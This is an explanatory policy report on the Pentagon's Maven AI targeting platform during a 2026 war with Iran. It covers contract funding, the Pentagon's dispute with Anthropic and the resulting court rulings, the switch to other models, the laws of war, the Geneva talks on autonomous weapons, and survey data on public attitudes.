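In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). The ceiling was $480 million. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised it by $795 million, to about $1.3 billion through 2029, according to *Pentagon AI Speeds Warfare in Iran Strikes, Raising Questions of Accountability* (The Daily Perspective, 2026). The Daily Perspective published AI-written articles, so its exact dates and amounts need some caution, but CSIS and Harper also report that the ceiling passed $1 billion in 2025. The stated reason for the increase was that commanders wanted the system sooner than the Pentagon had expected.

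The Marine Corps bought its own Maven license in September 2025, five months before the war began. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a larger license took effect on 1 October 2026 and opened Maven to every command in the service. The war may have increased the Marines' demand for the system.

| Date | Item | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
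|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Palantir's Maven contract | $480 million over five years | Ceiling | The Daily Perspective |
| May 2025 | Same contract | About $1.3 billion through 2029 | Ceiling | The Daily Perspective |
| July 2025 | Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office | Up to $200 million over two years | Ceiling | Michigan Public |
| Fiscal year 2027 | Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Request | CSIS |
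| September 2026 | "AI Arsenal" data centers | No public sum | Request | Harper |

### The Feinberg memo and the 2027 request

On 9 March, the tenth day of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon in a memo to make Maven a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record is an approved program with its own line in the long-term budget. Feinberg also gave the department 30 days to complete the platform's move to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Undersecretary Emil Michael was then to look into a permanent home for it.

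A budget line makes a program harder to cancel. A command that pays for software out of its own operating funds can cancel it when money is short, but ending a program of record usually takes a decision by the Pentagon's leaders and an argument with Congress. A budget line also gives Congress a specific item to question.

The first ten days of bombing probably had little influence on the memo. Feinberg justified it by citing Maven's importance to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the US services and their allies. The Pentagon has pursued versions of that idea since 2019, and a decision to move a program between offices normally takes longer than ten days to prepare. But the war did give Maven's supporters a much better sales argument, and Cameron Stanley has cited the 13,000 targets in speeches ever since.

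The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform. If the Pentagon used up Palantir's $1.3 billion ceiling evenly over five years, it would pay the company about $255 million a year. The request is nine times that, but it covers a second system and may also pay for computers, government staff and other contractors, so spending on Maven won't necessarily rise ninefold. CSIS gives no split between the two systems, so the amount for Maven alone is unclear. Congress decides how much of the request to fund.

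The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider effort, CJADC2, and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress toward them. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's work, that rules restricted the use of data, and that people often didn't know what others had learned from experiments.

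Maven could help with some of this. If every service uses the same platform, for example, each has less reason to build its own. But the Pentagon would still have to set the missing goals. If the goal were to get 90 percent of reports on mobile launchers to a unit in range within ten minutes, auditors could check each year whether the money had brought the Pentagon closer to it. Without such a goal, officials can cite the number of users or targets as evidence of success, but neither shows whether $2.3 billion was a sensible amount.

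Computing power is the other large item, and the surge in Maven's use during the campaign made the need for it more obvious. In September Deputy Undersecretary James Mazol said that funding a program called "AI Arsenal" was one of the department's main aims in Congress. The government would own the data centers and contractors would run them. The Pentagon also wants computers in the regions where it expects to fight, and smaller ones in containers near the front. Harper reports that the proposal was before Congress at the time but gives no sum.

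### Why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic began months before the war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account in its list of undisputed facts. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

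In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to agree, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

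Anthropic objected to the two uses for different reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully buy phone location data and collect public posts. No staff could read all of it, but a language model could combine it into a profile of every person in a city. If each step is legal, a promise to stick to lawful uses doesn't rule out such profiling.

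The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use AI for either purpose, but that companies must allow "all lawful purposes", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a vendor that restricted lawful uses would "insert itself into the chain of command" and endanger troops. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

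The Pentagon's worry is easiest to understand in borderline cases. A base under attack by 200 drones might want software to choose which ones to shoot down, because people are too slow. The contract might not make clear whether this is forbidden, and no commander would want to ask a company's lawyers during the attack. But Anthropic could not have stopped the base, because the limits existed only in the contract. The company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used its model. In practice, it could object afterwards or refuse to renew the contract.

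Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential.

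Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a few hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon usually applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

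For Anthropic, the ban on contractors was probably a much bigger threat than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Its agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic presented evidence in court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Many large companies do some business with the military and might have had to choose between it and Anthropic.

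### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August that the measures were "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The main evidence for the designation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. It relied on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not dispute that Anthropic lacked the access needed to tamper with it. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

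The Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage is hard to reconcile with the government's continued talks with Anthropic. Right after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and wrote that "we are very close here". In August, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model in sensitive areas.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a military truck maker from using Claude for payroll.

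The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority considered weighing such risks to be the defense secretary's job.

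The war visibly affected the same court's decision in April not to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The second concern would have counted for less in peacetime, though the court might still have sided with the Pentagon.

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It can't bar those contractors from using Claude elsewhere, and other federal agencies may buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing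 on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

### Which models Maven uses now

Maven now runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, but the change took months. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (by 2 September). On 17 March Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products that US forces were using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On that timeline, the move would have started in mid-April at the earliest, after the ceasefire, so Claude was probably Maven's main language model for the whole 38-day campaign.

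*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in classified systems. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The remaining 10 percent was a week past the department's deadline, unless the department had extended it. In October Shyam Sankar of Palantir told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

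OpenAI had announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after criticism from inside and outside the company. This suggests that the Pentagon could accept some written limits. How much those limits restrict the Pentagon depends on their wording. A clause that only repeats existing law, for example, would not address Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date.

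Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also reached agreements for classified networks. However, Michael compared only ChatGPT and Grok with Claude. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an incentive to say that the replacements were better. His comparison may also have been unfair. If the Pentagon stopped updating Claude after the ban, users were comparing a new ChatGPT with a Claude at least several months old. A fair test would give each model the same 200 intelligence reports and have analysts count the errors in the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Grok's speed is easy to measure, but a fast summary that leaves out the date of a record could do more harm than a slower one that includes it.

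Changing models also requires new tests. A prompt instruction against escalation that worked well with Claude may not work with Grok. The Pentagon has released no test results for any of the three models in Maven.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Michael concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. He told reporters that any company's model might fall behind its competitors, and he has promised that the department will "never again" depend on just one.

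Two suppliers are safer than one, particularly if staff can switch between them within a day, but several models don't help much if they share a weakness. For example, two models that read the same out-of-date database entry could both repeat it. And if all the suppliers have to accept the same "any lawful use" clause, changing models may not give the Pentagon a different view of which uses are safe.

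Palantir is harder to replace than any maker of language models. Palantir says its software can work with many models, but moving most of the Pentagon's classified work off Claude still took about half a year. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that connecting the platform to its data took seven years, and that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting. Each added use gives the Pentagon another reason to keep paying for the platform.

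The government owns Maven, which should make it easier to change contractors. But Palantir's documentation describes Maven as "powered by the Palantir Platform", and the military services still buy licenses. The government may therefore own the data and the functions built for it, while Palantir owns the underlying software, much of which a new contractor might have to rebuild. Project Maven continued after Google left in 2018, but it was then mostly an attempt to label drone video and had few users.

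Congress could reduce this dependence before it approves more money. It could ask the Pentagon to show that it can export its target records, map data and users' own tools in a form that another company's software can read. It could also require a yearly exercise in which one command works without Maven for several days. The exercise would be inconvenient but fairly cheap, and would show whether staffs can still do the job when the platform or its data centers fail.

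### Purchases by allies

NATO bought its own version of the platform, Maven Smart System NATO, in March 2025, only six months after setting out its requirements, according to The Daily Perspective. The campaign against Iran didn't prompt the purchase, which came almost a year before the attack. But the campaign may help Palantir sell to other governments, since the company can now cite the platform's use in a large war.

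A shared platform lets American officers pass a target record to a NATO headquarters without retyping it. But allies depend on the supplier even more than the Pentagon does. The Pentagon chose to remove Claude and set the deadline itself, although it struggled to meet it. A European government that had built its procedures around a model might have to adapt to a similar decision, made by Washington or Palantir, during a war of its own.

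## Calls for international rules on military AI

Anthropic's two restrictions on Claude were contract terms, and the Pentagon avoided them by changing suppliers. The laws of war cover every strike on Iran, whichever company supplies the software and whether or not software proposed the target. Most of the new rules that governments are discussing concern autonomous weapons and would hardly affect Maven.

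### The law that already applies

The duty of distinction allows forces to attack only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time of the attack. If Maven shows a warehouse as belonging to a missile brigade, that is evidence, but it doesn't make the warehouse a lawful target. An eleven-year-old record may prove very little, because the legal test depends on the building's role at the time of the attack.

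The duty of proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a genuine military target, if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If Maven recommended a strike on an empty launcher parked beside an apartment block, and the strike was expected to kill 30 residents, it would probably be unlawful. The answer might change if the launcher were about to fire at a city. Software can help estimate how many people live in the block, but there is no agreed formula for weighing their deaths against the military advantage. If the data omits the residents, the commander will see no civilian harm to weigh.

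The third duty is to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. AI affects this duty most, because what is feasible depends partly on the tools available. If Maven lets an analyst compare an old record with last week's image in one minute, the attacker will find it much harder to argue that the check wasn't feasible. Having to review hundreds of recommendations a day is a weak excuse for not checking a fixed building, because staff could have checked it before the war.

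None of these duties explicitly requires a person to approve each strike. They apply to the people who plan or decide on an attack, whatever software they use. An honest mistake after reasonable checks is usually not a war crime.

The most detailed version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The US is bound by the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which deal mainly with the wounded, prisoners and civilians under enemy control, and by the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare. It also accepts the three duties as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell officers to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates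 otherwise.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons. Developers must test them realistically, and senior officials must review and approve many of them before development and again before forces receive them. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

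The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find possible targets, alert the operator to them and help rank them, much as Maven does. As long as the operator selects the targets, the weapon doesn't normally need the senior review.

Maven by itself is an information and planning platform, so the directive doesn't clearly apply to it. But if Maven sends coordinates directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, a lawyer could argue that the software and the missile together form a semi-autonomous weapon. The requirement for human judgment would then apply, though probably not the senior review. Even so, the directive sets no minimum time for checking a recommendation and no maximum age for a target record.

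Congress has mostly asked for reports. A December 2023 law requires the defense secretary to report changes to the directive, and a December 2024 law requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Neither law requires reports on how officers use decision-support systems.

### Who wants new rules

Most calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons are years older than the war with Iran. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has worked for a treaty since 2013. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict, and limiting the rest. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026.

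The same groups repeated their demands in November 2026, before a conference in Geneva. The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year, and Guterres and Pope Leo XIV supported it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for a treaty. He warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible, according to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

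Some of these appeals now mention software that helps people choose targets. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that today's wars "have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". He also called for common methods of testing the most advanced AI systems and for holding the companies that build them accountable. But the binding treaty he asked for in the same speech was still one on lethal autonomous weapons.

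Iran's envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, named Maven and Claude to the Council as systems that US forces had used to process intelligence and identify targets, according to Kommersant's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране* (2026). He said that using advanced technology and private companies did not free the US and Israel from responsibility for violations of international law, and he demanded full compensation from the US. Press TV's headline, *Iran warns against weaponization of AI, demands accountability and reparations* (2026), presents the speech as a more general warning about military AI.

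Darzi's legal point is correct under existing law. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any tool, and the 1907 Hague Convention makes a state that breaks its rules liable to pay compensation. Even with a ban on autonomous weapons, Iran would still have difficulty finding a court, because the US no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and in 2018 announced its withdrawal from the treaty that Iran had used to sue it there. The US could also still veto any Security Council resolution.

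The Council had discussed AI two months earlier, in a meeting that France called. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the Council has since set up an informal expert group on technology, which first met on 18 November.

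No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and large majorities there favor rules. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. The US voted in favor and Russia against, but a year later the US opposed a similar resolution. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind states, though it can start treaty negotiations.

Another series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, covers all military uses of AI. The latest took place in A Coruña, Spain, in early February 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Iran. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its non-binding principles. The United States and China did not.

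### The Geneva conference

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that limits weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. Its 128 parties, including the United States and Russia, make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

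Prospects for the talks on autonomous weapons were poor by September because of resistance from the US and Russia, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama still went to the November conference with a proposal to start negotiations. They wanted rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), adds that they wanted to finish the negotiations within one year.

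The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they spent the week in informal talks. The US proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines.

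*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports match the main points. A clear majority first supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, but the text then became weaker day by day.

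| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
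| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty gave way during the last night because they feared leaving with nothing. Under the final decision, states will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and a group of government experts will report in 2028.

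A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a resolution, which Russia itself had proposed, setting up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that committee knew it was writing a treaty, while the Geneva decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and what it will contain. Any state can still veto it.

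Reports also divide the blame differently. Bot Mutiny's headline mentions only Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. Stanciuc also cites two EU diplomats, who said that Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the UK had resisted binding rules along with the US. France wanted a partly binding document, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Under a consensus rule, one determined opponent can block an agreement, so the others didn't have to show whether they would have used a veto.

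Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC expressed regret.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW. Norway did this when it started the "Oslo Process", which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Rauf thinks a similar effort on autonomous weapons depends on how the next two years of talks go and on whether the majority is willing to leave the CCW. The General Assembly is another option. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it by majority vote a few days later. But a treaty binds only the states that join, and the US and Russia are not party to the bans on cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines.

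### Why such a treaty would miss Maven

A person approves each strike that Maven recommends, so most versions of a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, even if the person took five seconds to approve a strike.

If a treaty on military AI required "meaningful human control", lawyers could argue that five seconds spent reviewing an old record doesn't meet that standard. But if it only required a human to authorize each attack, a military could comply by adding an approval button. Such a narrow treaty might encourage the kind of token approval that Maven's critics fear.

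*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against regulating "military AI" as a whole. It divides the category into kinds of system and shows that an objection to one kind may not apply to another. The worries about autonomous weapons include who is responsible when no person made the decision. With decision-support systems, a person did decide, and the worries are more about how the software framed the choice and whether the person trusted it too much. A ban on autonomous weapons would not address these problems.

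Wood and colleagues also note that the legality and ethics of a system usually depend more on how people use it than on the system itself. The same version of Maven can recommend both an isolated airfield and a truck in a crowded market. A rule for decision support would therefore have to set conditions of use. For example, it could require staff to compare every fixed target with an image less than 60 days old and record who made the comparison. Such a rule would also apply to lists made by hand, which is an advantage if the problem is old data, as it apparently was in the Minab school strike.

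The existing proposals that do cover Maven are weaker. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries endorsed. It explicitly includes decision-support systems and calls for training that reduces automation bias, but it is not binding and has no procedure for checking compliance. The principles from A Coruña are also voluntary, and the US didn't endorse them. Brian Hudson's proposal to pause bombing after grave civilian harm would cover Maven too, because it applies whatever technology is used, but nobody has adopted it.

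General AI laws don't fill the gap either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Guterres's proposed framework for advanced AI might cover a model such as Claude before a military buys it, but only if governments agreed not to add a similar exemption.

### The case against binding rules

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whatever the technology, and that a new treaty might create confusion about rules that already work. This argument is fairly strong in Maven's case, since hitting a school because nobody checked a record can already be unlawful, and a new ban on careless targeting would add little. But the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify targets is vague. Two lawyers could disagree about whether it requires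 a fresh image of every fixed target, and a specific rule would settle that before the bombing starts. Existing law also doesn't require a military to publish its investigations or test results.

A related argument is that restrictions could lead to more civilian deaths. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued that autonomous functions in weapons could make commanders more aware of nearby civilians and help them estimate the effects of an attack. This is plausible, since guided bombs are usually much less dangerous to people near the target than unguided ones. However, the argument is a reason to require evidence that a system reduces harm, and the Pentagon has published none for Maven in Iran. A rule about testing or record-keeping would also preserve most of these benefits.

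Another objection is that rivals would not comply. If the US had to wait for a human decision while an enemy's drones attacked without one, it could lose. This is a serious problem for air defense and for drones that lose contact with their operators. Skeptics can also point to Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines as they prepared for a possible Russian attack. If countries abandon rules whenever they feel threatened, the rules won't restrain them much in a major war.

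The objection is much less convincing for the deliberate strikes on Iran. US forces had air supremacy, and checking a fixed building more carefully would not have given Iran a chance to win. The duty to spare civilians also still applies when the other side breaks the law. A treaty may also change the behavior of countries that never join it. The US did not join the mine ban, for example, but for years it mostly avoided using antipersonnel mines.

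Verification may be the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones with the same hardware may differ only in a software setting that lets one of them attack without permission. Once the inspectors left, an operator could change the setting in minutes. A treaty that relied on hardware inspections would therefore be easy to evade.

Rules for decision-support software would be somewhat easier to check, because inspectors could use its logs to see how officers reviewed each target. The US would almost certainly refuse to show these logs to foreign inspectors, because the logs would reveal its sources and methods. Congress's auditors, or judges with security clearances, could examine them instead. Congress could then find out whether the Pentagon was following its own rules, though this would not reassure Iran.

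### What the public thinks

People in many countries seem to accept AI that proposes targets more readily than weapons that attack on their own. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos conducted the survey in January 2026, shortly before the war.

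Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). One use, "to identify potential targets for future air strikes", was very close to Maven's main function. Others ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people were more supportive of non-lethal uses than of lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, the most popular was identifying targets for later strikes, followed by suggesting attack options during combat and then the fully autonomous system. Average support for the autonomous system was still at or above the midpoint of 4 in every country except the UK, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, so an autonomous weapon built to attack would probably have scored lower.

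The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society. Someone who rated its benefits two points higher tended to rate the military uses about 0.9 points higher. People more willing to use military force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to people's average rating of the six uses, though it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous system.

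People who saw AI as more dangerous supported its military use slightly more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think a powerful technology is too dangerous to leave to rivals, but the survey can't test this. If they are right, warnings about the dangers of AI could increase support for military AI as well as for a treaty.

The survey had no question about treaties, and someone can find a use of AI appropriate and still want strict rules for it. The question about air strikes also didn't mention old data, thousands of targets or officers short of time. Researchers could repeat that question in a follow-up survey, and then ask half the participants about a system whose recommendations staff have only a minute to check. The repeated question would show whether opinion has changed since the war began, and the new one would show whether support depends on careful human review.
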